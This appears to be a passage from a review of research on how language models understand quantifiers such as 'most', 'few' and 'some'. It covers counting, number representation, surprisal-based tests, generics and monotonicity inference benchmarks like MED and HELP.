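Agreement with people also measures different things for exact and vague quantifiers. "More than half" has a right answer, so a model can match people by getting the arithmetic right, but for "many" it has to match how a particular group of people uses the word. Better arithmetic would therefore improve a model's score on exact quantifiers without improving its grasp of vague ones. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped more with exact quantifiers, and suggest this may be because such training often includes mathematics.

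### Describing pictures with quantifiers

When a model describes a picture wrongly, it may have misjudged the number of objects or misused the quantifier. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Raquel Montero and colleagues separated these two errors. They showed people and models pictures of 100 objects, a mix of black squares and white circles. For each picture, participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, and estimated the proportion of squares by choosing a range, such as 21 to 30 per cent.

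Montero and colleagues compared five models with 40 people in each of six languages: English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan. Two models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, were trained to reason at length before answering. The other three, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, were general-purpose models without that training. The study looked at three features of human quantification: how well people estimate numbers, how they order quantifiers on a scale, and which proportions they consider typical of each quantifier.

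The reasoning models estimated proportions much as people did. The general-purpose models tended to guess too low when more than half of the objects were squares, so their descriptions would have been unreliable even if they had used the quantifiers perfectly.

But they also misused the quantifiers. GPT-4o chose "most" for almost every proportion, and in half of those cases it estimated that between 40 and 70 per cent of the objects were squares. So it sometimes said "most" when its own estimate was below half. Miscounting can't explain that error, because the description conflicts with the model's estimate. In English, Gemma 3 did not use "most" for larger proportions than "many".

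The reasoning models ordered the quantifiers more like people did, from "a few" through "some" and "many" to "most". But GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many", and its preferences varied between languages in ways that people's did not. The models also missed some real differences between languages. For example, Catalan speakers as a group used the equivalents of "a few" and "some" for the same proportions, while o4-mini used them for different ones.

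People most often used "most" for 91 to 100 per cent, while the reasoning models most often used it for ranges between 51 and 70 per cent. Both uses are logically correct, since "most" is true of anything above half. People may have chosen it for very high proportions because "almost all" was not an option, and preferred "many" for smaller majorities. Montero and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer improves a model's counting but does not teach it how speakers vary in choosing between quantifiers that are both true.

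### Finding the members of a set

The studies of models' internal workings described below examine how models find, count and compare items. They do not test quantifiers such as "most" or "at least five", so they can show that a model has an ability these words require, but not that it uses that ability in response to them.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a Llama model with 70 billion parameters picks out the items in a list that fit a description. It focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes a query vector that determines which tokens it draws on most.

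Researchers ran a model on a prompt asking for the fruit in a list and saved the query vectors of 79 attention heads. They then inserted these vectors while the model processed a prompt asking for the vehicle in a different list. In 86 per cent of cases, the model picked the fruit in the new list, so the vectors had carried over the condition "is a fruit" rather than a particular answer. When the researchers disabled these heads, which make up less than 2 per cent of the model's heads, its accuracy at picking the right item fell from 100 to 22.5 per cent.

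But quantifiers may not depend on the same heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues also searched for the heads involved in counting items of a given kind and in checking whether there are any, the tasks closest to "at least five" and "some". Disabling those heads left accuracy at 90 per cent for counting and 99 per cent for checking, so the model must have another way to do both.

When the question came before the list, the model instead marked whether each item fit as it processed the list, then looked up the marks at the end. The computation behind "most of these are fruit" might therefore depend on whether the sentence comes before or after the list.

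### Counting

Several studies report that a model's hidden states can contain the right count even when its answer is wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Some models nearly always answered 1.

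Probes did much better, recovering the number of letters at the last token of the word with over 80 per cent accuracy in most layers, on words not seen in training. For Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a prediction as if it came from the last one. They found that the final layers lowered the probability of the right count. When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, its final layer raised the probability of the answer 1 by about 30 percentage points.

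The probes may overstate how much information the model encodes about letter counts. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could partly predict a letter's count from the word's length alone.

The same worry applies more strongly to *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026), which tested whether small models can count how often "apple" is repeated in a list. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B output 8 and Llama-3.2-3B output 14. Probes trained on lists of 3 to 15 apples recovered the count almost perfectly, but the count rises exactly with the length of the prompt, so the probes may have detected length instead.

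Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to a feed-forward block late in the network. Such a block processes each token's vector separately. With this block removed, the 1B model still answered 8 for ten apples. In the 3B model, replacing the block's output with its average on lists of different words changed the answer from 14 to 11. The block clearly influences the answer, but these results do not show that the model would have counted correctly without it.

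In another test, more relevant to quantifiers, Venkatesh replaced one of the ten apples with a banana and asked for the number of apples. All five models failed when spaces separated the words. Qwen2.5-3B, which counts ten apples correctly, answered 10, as if it had counted every word. It answered 0 for a list containing only bananas, so it can distinguish the words to some extent. But to judge whether most items are apples, a model has to separate the apples from the rest reliably.

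Larger and newer models can count more items, but they also have limits. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how many identical items each of 205 models could count before wrong answers outnumbered right ones. The median was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a leading model from 2026, reached 317. Turning on written reasoning did not change the median result across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models. Dai and Fan explain that a model can't use notes to keep its place among identical items, because nothing distinguishes one item from the next.

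These errors don't look like the ones an approximate sense of number would produce. Accuracy stays almost perfect up to a model's limit, then falls from above 80 to below 20 per cent within a narrow range. Wrong answers beyond the limit are often off by exactly 100, or are round numbers regardless of the true count. Most quantifier tests involve far fewer than 50 items, so the limit is unlikely to explain a current model's mistakes on them.

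Dai and Fan also tested whether six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, use the count that a probe finds. A probe could read the right count at the last token of the prompt, but changing it there almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count across the positions of the items, in the middle layers, did change the answer in three of the models.

Written reasoning works differently when the items have names, as the people in a model-checking test do. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied how a Qwen and a Gemma model count by listing the relevant cities from a long text. As each model finished writing one city, the researchers replaced its hidden states with those from a point one city further on. The model then skipped a city in 24 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma, compared with none for Qwen and two for Gemma in control trials that didn't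 change the position. This is good evidence that the models keep track of their place in the list and use it to decide what to write next.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) applied a similar method to images, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Replacing the hidden states of the image tokens with those from a picture with a different number of objects strongly affected the model's answer, but only before about layer 15. The correct number became the model's top prediction only in layers 27 and 28.

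### Representing and comparing numbers

Once a model has two counts, it has to represent them in a form it can compare. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that models from different families represent written numbers in almost the same way, as combinations of waves with different frequencies. The waves together specify a number, a little like the way a clock's hands together show the time. The researchers designed probes for this pattern and used them to recover the exact value of numbers in ordinary text, with over 90 per cent accuracy in most cases.

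Other studies found a resemblance to human estimation. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the distance between neighbouring numbers in the hidden states shrinks as the numbers grow, so that 90 and 91 are closer together than 10 and 11. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in these distances, while its number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent. A probe can still recover the exact value, so compressed spacing does not mean that the model represents numbers only roughly.

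Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for the mechanism that compares two numbers. They gave six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and each model answered at least 98 per cent correctly. In the Qwen models, one or two attention heads in a middle or late layer had by far the largest effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the main patterns in the hidden states separated "yes" cases from "no" cases only after layer 24. Pushing the output of either of two heads in that layer in one direction often reversed the answer.

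Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered just as reliably, but the same kind of analysis found the distinction in earlier layers and did not single out a small group of heads. The comparison was apparently spread across many components, so similar accuracy on "most" would not imply that two models use the same method. Bhardia and colleagues tested only comparisons of written numbers and leave open whether the same "greater than" signal appears when a model compares quantities of objects.

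## Do models' predictions change correctly between "most" and "few"?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers asked a model a question about a quantified sentence, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the question rather than misunderstanding the quantifier. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. "Mail" should be likely after "most postmen carry" and less likely after "few postmen carry", because "few postmen carry mail" is false on any reasonable threshold for "few".

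Researchers usually report surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, so more likely words have lower surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3.

### Inverse scaling after "few"

In 2022 James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen reported that language models got worse at handling "few" as they got larger. Such inverse scaling is rare. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the probabilities they had released and blamed the result on their method.

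The test sentences came from *Quantifiers more or less quantify online* (Urbach and Kutas, 2010), a study of human readers. They were built from 120 phrases such as "postmen carry", each with a typical ending ("mail") and an atypical one ("oil"). Each phrase appears with both endings and four quantifiers, two of the "most" type, such as "most" and "almost all", and two of the "few" type, such as "few" and "almost no", for a total of 960 sentences. Michaelov and Bergen tested five families of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters: GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT from OpenAI, OPT from Meta, and the open models from the research group EleutherAI.

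A model counted as correct after "most" if it gave the typical word a lower surprisal than the atypical one, and after "few" if it did the reverse. By this measure, larger models did better after "most" and worse after "few".

Gupta then applied the same measure to the phrases without a quantifier and got almost identical curves. Without a quantifier, the two scores add up to 100 per cent. A model that gives the typical word the higher probability in 90 per cent of the phrases would score 90 per cent by the standard for "most" and 10 per cent by the standard for "few". As larger models learn which objects go with which subjects, their score on "few" has to fall unless the quantifier changes the probabilities enough to make the typical word the less likely one.

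Gupta's conclusion that the measure captures typicality, not comprehension of quantifiers, goes too far, because a model whose preference reversed after "few" would have scored well. The matching curves show that this seldom happened, so Michaelov and Bergen had found a real limit on the influence of "few". But the fall in scores as models get larger does not show that larger models understand "few" less well, because better knowledge of what postmen carry would produce the same fall.

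Gupta also objects that the atypical words are arbitrary. One version of GPT-2 gave "fish" an even lower probability than "oil" after "most postmen carry", and choosing a different word could change the score.

### One item under both measures

Gupta instead keeps the word the same and changes the quantifier. "Mail" should have lower surprisal after "most" than after "few", and the reverse should hold for "oil". The following invented probabilities show how the two measures can give different results.

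| | "mail" after "most" | "oil" after "most" | "mail" after "few" | "oil" after "few" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1% | 3% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Large model | 40% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.4% |

Michaelov and Bergen's measure for "few" uses only the last two columns. On this item, the small model passes because it gives "oil" a higher probability than "mail", while the large model fails because it still gives "mail" the higher probability.

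Gupta's measure compares each word's probability with "most" to its probability with "few". Changing "most" to "few" should make "mail" less likely and "oil" more likely. The small model fails on both words because it does the opposite. The large model passes on both, lowering the probability of "mail" from 40 to 10 per cent and raising that of "oil" from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. The small model passed the first test only because it had not learned that postmen carry mail.

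On the real data, Gupta found that accuracy by this second measure rose with model size. The highest score, from the largest GPT-3 model, was only about 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model that responded correctly to the quantifier in 22 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest would get the same score.

Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, argue that even this result may be misleading. A model that gives every word a lower surprisal after "most" than after "few" will be right about all the typical words and wrong about all the atypical ones, so it will score 50 per cent without distinguishing the quantifiers' meanings. Collacciani and colleagues found this general preference for "most" in models including GPT-2 and Mistral, but they averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, including the quantifier. "Few" rarely begins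 a sentence. In *MGen*, a collection of general statements from web pages and academic papers, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) found 173,021 sentences with "most" and only 8,085 with "few". A sentence with "few" may therefore have a higher surprisal simply because the word "few" does.

Some evidence suggests that the preference also affects later words. In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) ran the same kind of sentences through two recurrent networks, an older type of language model. In one of them, the object's surprisal was higher overall after "few"-type quantifiers than after "most"-type ones. But a constant preference for "most" would keep Gupta's score at 50 per cent, so it can't explain why larger models scored above that.

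A better measure would combine the two comparisons, so that any general preference cancels out. With S for surprisal, the effect of the quantifier on the postmen item is:

[S(oil | most) − S(mail | most)] − [S(oil | few) − S(mail | few)]

A positive value means that "few" changed the relative likelihood of the two words in the right direction. In the invented example, the large model makes "mail" 400 times as likely as "oil" after "most", and 25 times as likely after "few". The ratio shrinks by a factor of 16, so the value is 4 in base-2 logarithms. For the small model, the value is about −1.2. Gupta does not report this measure, but it would address the objection from Collacciani and colleagues without bringing back the problem of typicality.

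### People's responses to the same sentences

People's plausibility judgements do reverse between "most" and "few". In Urbach and Kutas's study, people rated the atypical endings as more plausible than the typical ones after "few".

Their immediate responses were different. Urbach and Kutas also recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when the context makes the word easier to process. Typical words produced a smaller N400 after "most" than after "few", but even after "few" they produced a smaller one than atypical words did. Atypical words produced the same response after both quantifiers. People's brain responses would therefore also fail on "few" by Michaelov and Bergen's measure, and would pass only on typical words by Gupta's. The two recurrent networks from 2020 did not show even this partial effect, as the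 surprisal of typical words did not differ significantly between "most" and "few".

People handle "few" better when the sentence is presented naturally. Urbach, DeLong and Kutas (2015), in *Quantifiers are incrementally interpreted in context, more than less*, put a sentence such as "Alex was an unusual toddler" before one about what few or most children prefer. The N400 effect reversed with the quantifier, but only when participants did not also have to judge plausibility. Freunberger and Nieuwland (2016), in *Incremental comprehension of spoken quantifier sentences*, played recordings of sentences about what "practically all" or "practically no" postmen prefer. With both quantifiers, words that made the sentence true produced a smaller N400 than words that made it false.

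Context matters because a true continuation can be unlikely. "Few postmen carry oil" is true, but hardly anyone would have a reason to say it. People tend to use "few" where a listener might have expected many, as in "few students did the reading". Even a model that represented the meaning of "few" perfectly could therefore give "mail" a higher probability than "oil" after "few postmen carry".

Gupta's comparison is therefore the better measure of the meaning of "few". It isolates the quantifier's effect, while the original measure also requires that effect to outweigh everything the model has learned about postmen. But Gupta's standard is low, because "mail" only has to become slightly less likely. A model could meet it by associating "few" with unexpected words, without representing how the two sets are related.

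### Asking the model instead

If surprisal resembles people's immediate responses, a direct question might be closer to their considered judgements. Collacciani and colleagues asked 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to choose the most truthful of five sentences that differed only in their first word ("no", "few", "some", "most" or "all"). For 120 atypical statements, such as "smugglers transport umbrellas", the intended answer was "few". Llama chose it 9 per cent of the time and Mistral never did.

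These scores probably understate the models' ability, because the question asks for the most truthful quantifier but the answer key uses the one people would find most informative. Both models overused "some", and "some smugglers transport umbrellas" is surely true. So is "some clocks are round", although the answer key required "most".

Results from newer models suggest that neither method is better in general. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compares them on 17 open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, using 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. Forty of the pairs contain adverbs such as "mostly", which act as quantifiers, and the emphasis determines which set is the restrictor. If Dolly usually pays cash when she buys rugs, then "Dolly mostly uses CASH to buy rugs" is true, but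 "Dolly mostly uses cash to buy RUGS" does not follow, because it is about what she spends her cash on.

Across all the pairs, every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance. When Pasternak instead asked the models which sentence was better, small models did worse, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce emphasis unprompted, so the probability of an emphasised word partly reflects style. Odd sentences such as "few postmen carry oil" may have the same problem, since their probability depends on both what they mean and whether anyone would write them.

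### Evidence from generic sentences

Sentences taken from real text avoid some of this artificiality. In *Generics are not quantificational*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026) used model probabilities to compare thousands of such sentences, some with quantifiers and some without. Those without are generics, such as "ravens are black", which state a generalisation but allow exceptions. The researchers report that language models recover many semantic facts about quantifiers, as well as differences between generics and their closest quantified counterparts. They argue from those differences that generics do not contain a hidden quantifier.

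An earlier study by largely the same group shows how such a test works and what kind of fact it can recover. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) collected 2,873 sentences from web text and Reddit and tested three Mistral models as follows:

1. They removed the quantifier, if there was one, to get a bare sentence such as "tigers have stripes".
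2. They made four versions of it, beginning with "all", "most", "some" or no quantifier.
3. They measured the average surprisal of the words after the verb, here "stripes", in each version.
4. They took the version with the lowest surprisal as the best fit and compared it with what the writer had used.

The best fit was most often the quantifier the writer had used. "All" and "most" are interchangeable in many contexts, as are "most" and "some", but "all" and "some" are further apart. The models' errors followed this order. When the original was "some", for example, the best fit was often "most" but rarely "all". The results were less clear on a larger collection, where the best fit was often "all" for sentences written with "some". The researchers attribute this to noise in that collection, which includes sentences like "some aardvarks dig holes".

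Like Gupta's measure, this test keeps the predicted words the same and changes only the quantifier. A general preference for one quantifier can't explain the success, because the best-fitting quantifier changed with the sentence. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain all of it, since the Reddit comments date from 2024, after the first of the models was released. The results are therefore good evidence that models associate "all", "most" and "some" with different kinds of generalisation. They are weaker evidence that a model can work out what follows from a quantifier, because it could have learned from text that "all" goes with definitions and "some" with looser claims. The 2024 study also left "few" for later work, so it doesn't settle the dispute over Michaelov and Bergen's result.

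It does cast doubt on another of Gupta's findings. In a second experiment, Gupta compared each phrase with a quantifier to the same phrase without one. "Most" was supposed to make "mail" more likely than it was after "postmen carry" alone, and "few" was supposed to make it less likely. Larger models did better on "few" but worse on "most", which Gupta calls inverse scaling for "most".

But "postmen carry mail" is a generic. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues found that "all" and "most" were each the best-fitting explicit quantifier for natural generics about 40 per cent of the time, and "some" about 18 per cent. If the plain sentence already suggests that all or most postmen carry mail, adding "most" need not raise a model's probability for "mail". A fall in that probability from 45 to 40 per cent would count as an error in Gupta's experiment, although it might reflect the difference between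 a general rule and a majority.

Recent models also distinguish generics from statements about a majority. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including two reasoning models from 2026, to rate generics. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though they rated right-handedness as common among Canadians. The models' ratings depended partly on whether a property was characteristic of the kind, so a plain plural is not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of "most".

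Another way to remove the influence of typicality is to use unfamiliar properties, which a model cannot judge from what bears, for example, are usually like. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, adapted an experiment on children for models that take images as well as text. They told a model that "all bears", "some bears" or, generically, "bears" had an unfamiliar property, then measured the probability of "yes" when they asked whether a particular bear had it. They tested two models that had reliably recognised the animals and passed simpler tests of "all" and "some". Both gave "yes" the highest probability after "all bears", a lower one after "bears" and the lowest after "some bears", the same order as children and adults.

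## What do tests of monotonicity inference show?

When a model concludes that a particular bear has a property because all bears have it, it reasons from a larger set to a smaller one. Tests of monotonicity inference check this kind of reasoning in both directions, with many quantifiers.

### How to build an item

An item is a pair of sentences that differ in one phrase. Its author takes a premise and replaces a phrase with a more general one ("dogs" becomes "animals") or a more specific one ("dogs" becomes "small dogs"). The model has to say whether the premise entails the new sentence, the hypothesis. The right answer depends on the kind of replacement and on the direction of monotonicity at that position:

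| Position | Replacement is more general | Replacement is more specific |
|---|---|---|
| upward monotone | entails | does not entail |
| downward monotone | does not entail | entails |
| neither | does not entail | does not entail |

For example, "some puppies ran" entails "some dogs ran", because "dogs" is more general than "puppies" and the restrictor of "some" is upward monotone. "No cats ran" entails "no small cats ran", because "small cats" is more specific than "cats" and the restrictor of "no" is downward monotone.

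A second downward operator reverses the direction again. "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "every cook who is not a man ran". The phrase "tall man" is in the scope of "not", which reverses the direction once, and in the restrictor of "every", which reverses it back. The position is therefore upward monotone, and the more general "man" can replace "tall man". The entailment holds because any cook who is not a man is also not a tall man, and so is one of the cooks who ran according to the first sentence.

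Swapping the premise and hypothesis of an upward or downward item reverses the answer. For example, "some puppies ran" entails "some dogs ran", but "some dogs ran" does not entail "some puppies ran". Researchers can use such swaps to balance the two answers in a test.

Even on a balanced test, a model can get half the items right while ignoring the quantifier. Suppose it treats every position as upward monotone, so that it answers "entails" whenever the new phrase is more general and "does not entail" whenever it is more specific. On a test of 400 items it would do as follows:

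| Position | Replacement | Items | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| upward | more general | 100 | 100 |
| upward | more specific | 100 | 100 |
| downward | more general | 100 | 0 |
| downward | more specific | 100 | 0 |
| all | | 400 | 200 |

Its overall score is 50 per cent, about what guessing would produce. But it scores 100 per cent on upward items and zero on downward ones, whereas guessing would score about 50 per cent on each. An overall score near 50 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the scores for each direction.

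### MED

The best-known test of this kind is the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* They built it as follows:

1. A program marked the direction of monotonicity of the phrases in a collection of ordinary sentences.
2. Workers recruited online replaced a marked phrase with more specific ones, producing 15,339 pairs.
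3. Three workers judged whether the premise of each pair entailed the hypothesis, or marked the pair as unnatural.
4. The researchers kept the 3,354 pairs for which all three workers gave the answer that monotonicity predicts. By exchanging premises and hypotheses where possible, they increased these to 4,068.
5. They added 1,314 items from linguistics publications and two older test sets.

MED has 5,382 items, of which 1,820 are upward, 3,270 downward and 292 neither. Only 22 per cent of the workers' pairs were kept after the fourth step, and for 3,650 pairs none of the three workers gave the predicted answer. The crowdsourced part of MED contains only items that people agreed on, so it can't be used to measure how often people draw such inferences correctly.

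Some of the labels are also debatable. One example in Yanaka and colleagues' paper treats "reading a magazine" as entailing "reading a book". MED also classifies "few" as downward monotone in both arguments and "many" as upward monotone in both, which is right when the words describe a number but not when they describe a proportion. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that semanticists still dispute the classification of several such words, including "only". But these doubts affect individual items and can't explain error rates as high as those in the table. The table gives accuracy for models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. MED has two possible answers, so Yanaka and colleagues counted "contradicts" as "does not entail".

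| Model | Training data | All (%) | Upward (%) | Downward (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | SNLI | 54.6 | 53.5 | 57.6 | 27.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 53.8 | 71.1 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 51.4 | 66.1 | 42.1 | 64.4 |
| KIM | SNLI | 48.0 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 53.1 |
| BERT | SNLI | 45.8 | 50.1 | 46.8 | 7.5 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 44.7 | 82.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 71.6 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 59.9 |

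BERT trained on MultiNLI comes close to treating every context as upward. It scored 22.8 per cent on downward items, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 37 per cent it would get by always answering "does not entail", so it must have drawn many inferences in the wrong direction. KIM shows a milder version of the same pattern even though it had access to a database of word meanings, so information such as the fact that puppies are dogs was not enough to prevent these errors.

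### A rule about length

The items with "and" and "or" suggest that BERT was not quite treating every position as upward monotone. Adding "and danced" to "sang" makes the phrase more specific, while adding "or danced" makes it more general, but both make the sentence longer. We can therefore compare two rules the model might follow. It might work out which phrase is more general and treat every position as upward, or it might answer "entails" if the hypothesis is the shorter sentence and "does not entail" if it is the longer one.

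| Items | Always-upward rule (%) | Shorter-sentence rule (%) | BERT trained on MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| upward, with "and" | 100 | 100 | 94.3 |
| upward, with "or" | 100 | 0 | 4.2 |
| downward, with "and" | 0 | 0 | 24.5 |
| downward, with "or" | 0 | 100 | 80.4 |

BERT's scores fit the rule about length much better. It rejected valid inferences such as "every man sang" to "every man sang or danced", and it got most of the downward items with "or" right because the shorter sentence does follow in those items. On downward items that depended on word meanings, such as those replacing "music" with "rock 'n' roll", BERT scored 46.1 per cent, close to guessing. On the other downward items, where people had mostly added or removed words, it scored 18.8 per cent.

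This rule works well on ordinary NLI data, where people mostly write hypotheses that leave something out. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among the about 392,000 pairs in the MultiNLI training set, so a model trained on it gets almost no evidence that adding a word can preserve truth.

### Training on HELP

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built *HELP*, a set of about 36,000 training pairs, to find out whether the problem was a lack of examples. A program found quantifiers, negations and other operators in sentences from the same collection, worked out the direction of each argument, and either replaced a word with a more general or specific one from the dictionary database WordNet or deleted part of a phrase. It then swapped the premise and hypothesis to get more pairs. HELP has 21,192 downward pairs, 7,784 upward pairs and 1,105 that are neither, while the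 rest add phrases with "and" or "or". Of 500 pairs the researchers checked, 146 were unnatural, including one with the sentence "You have no driving happening".

Adding HELP to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on MED's downward items from 22.8 to 70.3 per cent and lowered it on upward items from 82.7 to 76.0. Its accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed (84.6 per cent before and 84.4 after). So the shortage of downward examples in the training data was a large part of the reason for BERT's low accuracy on downward items.

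But BERT may not have learned to work out the direction from the sentence. Yanaka and colleagues trained it on between 50 and 5,000 pairs from HELP, either all upward or all downward. Training on more upward pairs made it better on upward items and worse on downward ones, and training on more downward pairs did the reverse. They then trained it on 5,000 pairs with varying proportions of the two directions. When more than half of the pairs were downward, BERT did better on downward items than on upward ones. They conclude that accuracy depends solely on which direction is in the majority in the training data.

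"Solely" is too strong, since BERT did fairly well in both directions when trained on both MultiNLI and HELP. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the many upward pairs in MultiNLI offset the downward pairs in HELP. Still, a model that computed the direction from the quantifier and its arguments should not get worse at upward items after training on more downward ones.

The items with two reversals support this interpretation. MED has 240 upward items in which the changed phrase sits under two downward operators. BERT got 74.2 per cent of them right before training on HELP and only 28.7 per cent afterwards. Before this training, it could get them right by ignoring both operators. The training apparently taught it that words such as "not" and "every" reverse the direction of inference, but not that two reversals cancel out.

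BERT's overall score of 71.6 per cent after training on HELP is also less impressive than it looks. In MED, "entails" is the right answer for 63 per cent of downward items, but for only 35 per cent of upward items and 5 per cent of the rest. A model that could recognise downward items would score 66 per cent by answering "entails" to all of them and "does not entail" to everything else, without distinguishing more general replacements from more specific ones.

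Yanaka and colleagues tried to rule out a related shortcut by training a model to answer from the hypotheses alone. Trained on MultiNLI, it scored 24.4 per cent on MED, and they conclude that the hypotheses alone don't predict MED's answers. But MED has only two possible answers, so a score that far below 50 per cent is evidence that the hypotheses do contain a cue, because reversing the model's answers would give 75.6 per cent.

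More training examples helped with some inferences more than others. In the *HELP* study, models trained with and without the new pairs all failed on the same 68 items from two older test sets. In 44 of these, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the inference is invalid, as in the inference from "He is either in London or in Paris" to "He is in London". HELP contains about 21,000 pairs in which the shorter sentence does not follow from the longer one, or the longer one follows from the shorter, so Yanaka and colleagues doubt that a lack of data explains these failures.

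"Few" was another persistent problem. Of the 394 MED items that every model got wrong, 148 were downward items with "few". When the researchers replaced "few" with "a few", or removed it, BERT gave the same answers, even though the change reverses the direction of inference. BERT apparently wasn't using the difference between "few" and "a few".

### Unseen combinations of quantifier and replacement

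A model could also do well after such training by memorising how each quantifier behaves with each kind of replacement. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, tested for this by controlling which combinations a model saw. They used four upward quantifiers ("some", "at least three", "more than three" and "a few"), four downward ones ("no", "at most three", "less than three" and "few") and seven kinds of replacement. One kind swaps a noun for a more general or more specific one, and the others add or remove an adjective, an adverb, a prepositional phrase, a relative clause, or a phrase with "and" or "or".

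Eight quantifiers and seven kinds of replacement make 56 combinations. The smallest training set contained 14 of them, covering one quantifier with all seven kinds of replacement and all eight quantifiers with one kind. The other 42 were for testing. For example, the training set might include "some" with every kind of replacement but "no" only with exchanged nouns, as in "no animals ran" and "no dogs ran". The model then had to predict whether "no dogs ran" entails "no small dogs ran".

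With this split, a model can't pass by recalling the combination, because it has never seen it. Unfamiliar words can't explain a failure, because the model has seen every quantifier and every kind of replacement separately. The researchers balanced the directions and the answers, so favouring one direction or one answer doesn't help. They confirmed every label with an automatic theorem prover.

BERT scored about 75 per cent with the smallest training set. When the researchers added all seven kinds of replacement for one more upward and one more downward quantifier, it scored 100 per cent on the rest. It had learned to sort quantifiers into two classes and generalise from one member of a class to the others, rather than just memorising individual cases. Two older types of network without general training on text scored at chance with the smallest set and never reached 100 per cent.

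But BERT's success depended on the form of the sentences. Its accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers put an adverb at the start, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", or moved the changed phrase from the subject to the object. Neither edit affects the inference. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating the answer from the beginning of the two sentences.

The split still allows some shortcuts. Each quantifier has the same direction in both arguments, so a model never has to identify which argument changed, as it would with "all" or "most". Each quantifier also appears in the training data, so a model could learn two lists of four phrases, one for each direction.

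The researchers also tested sentences with nested relative clauses, such as "some animals which chased some cats which followed some dogs ran". Depth 1 has no relative clause, and each further level adds one. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Trained on | Depth 1 (%) | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 3 (%) | Depth 4 (%) | Depth 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depths 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
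| depths 1 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.9 | 53.5 |
| depth 3 only | 49.6 | 49.8 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

BERT could partly handle sentences one level deeper than those in its training data, but it was close to guessing on sentences two levels deeper. The most surprising result is in the last row, where a model that answered every item with two relative clauses correctly was at chance on sentences like "some dogs ran". Simple sentences should have been easier for a model that worked out the direction step by step. Part of the drop may come from the training, since a model that has seen only long sentences may handle any short one badly.

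### Other languages

Wijnholds (2023), in *Assessing Monotonicity Reasoning in Dutch through Natural Language Inference*, tested three models related to BERT on a Dutch translation of MED. The two Dutch models scored 61 to 65 per cent on upward items and 39 per cent on downward ones. A multilingual version of BERT had the highest overall score, 49.7 per cent. It scored 65.6 per cent on upward items and 36.7 per cent on downward ones, but a model that always answered "does not entail" would get the same scores, so they are not evidence of ability.

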